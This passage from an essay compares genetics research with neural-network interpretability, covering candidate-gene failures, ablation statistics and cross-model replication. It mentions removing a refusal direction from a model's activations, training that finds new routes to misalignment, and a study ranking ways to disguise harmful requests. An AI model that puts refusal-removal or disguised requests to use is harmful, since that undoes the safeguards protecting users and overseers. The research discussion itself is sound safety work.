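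Genetic variants can also affect disease by changing what people expose themselves to. Gage, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *G = E*, point out that a variant may show up in a study of a disease because it makes people more likely to smoke or drink. A model's weights can't have this kind of indirect effect when researchers test it on a fixed list of prompts, because its behavior doesn't change which prompts it gets. But when a model acts over many steps, its early actions can change what it reads later.

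Network researchers have much better access to the system they study than geneticists do. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, writes that we have "essentially zero knowledge" of how genetic differences produce differences in human behaviour. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, note that exhaustive studies of how genes map to traits have, with few exceptions, been possible only where a computer can work out the trait from the genetic sequence. A neural network meets that condition. Anyone who has the weights can read them all, change any of them, rerun the same prompt and then restore the original values.

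Even with complete access to a network, researchers can't search it exhaustively. At one second per test, one machine would take about 250 years to change each of 8 billion weights in turn, and it would miss every effect that depends on a combination of weights. Researchers can use their access to check almost any particular explanation, but they have to think of it first.

### Drugs and internal states

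A treatment can work without reversing the cause of a disorder. Lewontin stresses that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment does. Slate Star Codex gives the example that Prozac may help a person who is depressed because a grandfather died. Similarly, developers can suppress refusal or misalignment by removing a direction from a model's activations, without finding the weights that produced the behavior.

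The comparison also holds for side effects. Spence and colleagues suggest that genes with narrow effects may make better drug targets, because drugs that act on them should affect less of the body. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B also made the model worse at moral judgement, much as a drug developer would expect side effects from a target with many roles.

A drug may relieve depression through a process unrelated to its original cause, and doctors cannot directly measure a patient's liability to depression. In a neural network, researchers can measure the signal along a direction, remove it and see how much of the behaviour remains. In that sense, they understand their intervention much better than doctors understand the drug.

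An intervention on a model may also be less secure than a medical treatment. A treatment succeeds if the patient stays well, even if the inherited risk remains. But a developer who releases a model's weights has to consider that other people can switch off the intervention or train the model further, and BLOCK-EM showed that training can find another route to misalignment while the original features stay blocked. Doctors also choose drugs that have worked across many patients, whereas a direction found in one model may have little effect in another, as the failed transplant of a misalignment persona showed.

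### Earlier writing on the comparison

Most published work that connects genetics and neural networks uses the networks only as tools for studying genes, as in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024). In the most developed analogy between the two, *The Genomic Code* (2024), Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. In their account, evolution produces the code, and a growing embryo decodes it into a body. They use this to explain how breeders can change one trait without shifting the average of the others, even though most traits depend on many variants and most variants affect many traits. They propose that combinations of variants form independent directions, much as some image generators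 can alter a face's age without altering its expression.

This applies the idea of many weights acting through a few shared states to biology. It supports the view that a polygenic trait can still be easy to change if many variants can be shifted together. Mitchell and Cheney claim only that the two systems share abstract principles. They say the metaphor is limited by differences in how each system acquires its code and in the structure of the network that holds it. For instance, new neural networks usually start from random weights, whereas every organism inherits a finished code. An embryo also has to build its own decoder as it grows. Mitchell and Cheney don't address whether editing one component would remove a learned disposition.

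Slate Star Codex argues more broadly that fields with slow progress may be looking for one cause where there are thousands. It suggests measuring everything and combining the results into a single predictive score. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work for depression, because measuring so many causes would be very expensive and they all influence one another. Expense is a weaker objection for neural networks, where the measurements are already available, but the interactions among causes are still a serious problem.

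### Small studies of favoured components

The candidate-gene literature is the most practically useful part of the comparison. Geneticists chose plausible genes, tested them in small samples and published effects that later failed to replicate. They also misjudged how complicated the genetics would be. Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health in the late 1990s, says he was wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and that nearly everyone else made the same mistake.

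An ablation is an experiment, so hidden differences in ancestry cannot produce a false result as they can in a genetic association study, but picking the largest effect from many ablations can. Suppose researchers ablate each of 1,000 neurons, none of which has any effect, and measure the rate of bad answers with a standard error of one percentage point. The most promising neuron will still appear to lower the rate by about 3.2 points. Testing it again on new prompts would usually expose the mistake. Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution by using half of a model's answers to select the prompts on which it failed most often and the other half to measure the failure rate.

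Testing a model on new prompts cannot show whether a result is specific to that model. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 ways of disguising a harmful request by how well they worked on different models. The most effective method for one model was also the most effective for another from the same pretraining run in 67% of cases, compared with 27% for a model from a different run on the same text. When they compared two collections of text by testing one model trained on each, they ranked the collections in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per collection instead of one reduced the typical error in the average failure rate from 3.44 percentage points to 1.99.

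Many findings about dispositions in networks come from a single base model. A component that controls sycophancy in that model may be a general feature of how such models work, or it may be an accident of one training run. Repeating the fine-tuning with another seed would not show which, because every copy would inherit the same accident. Researchers would need to compare models from separate pretraining runs. They would also need to search for the component again in each model, because its position in one network has no fixed counterpart in another.
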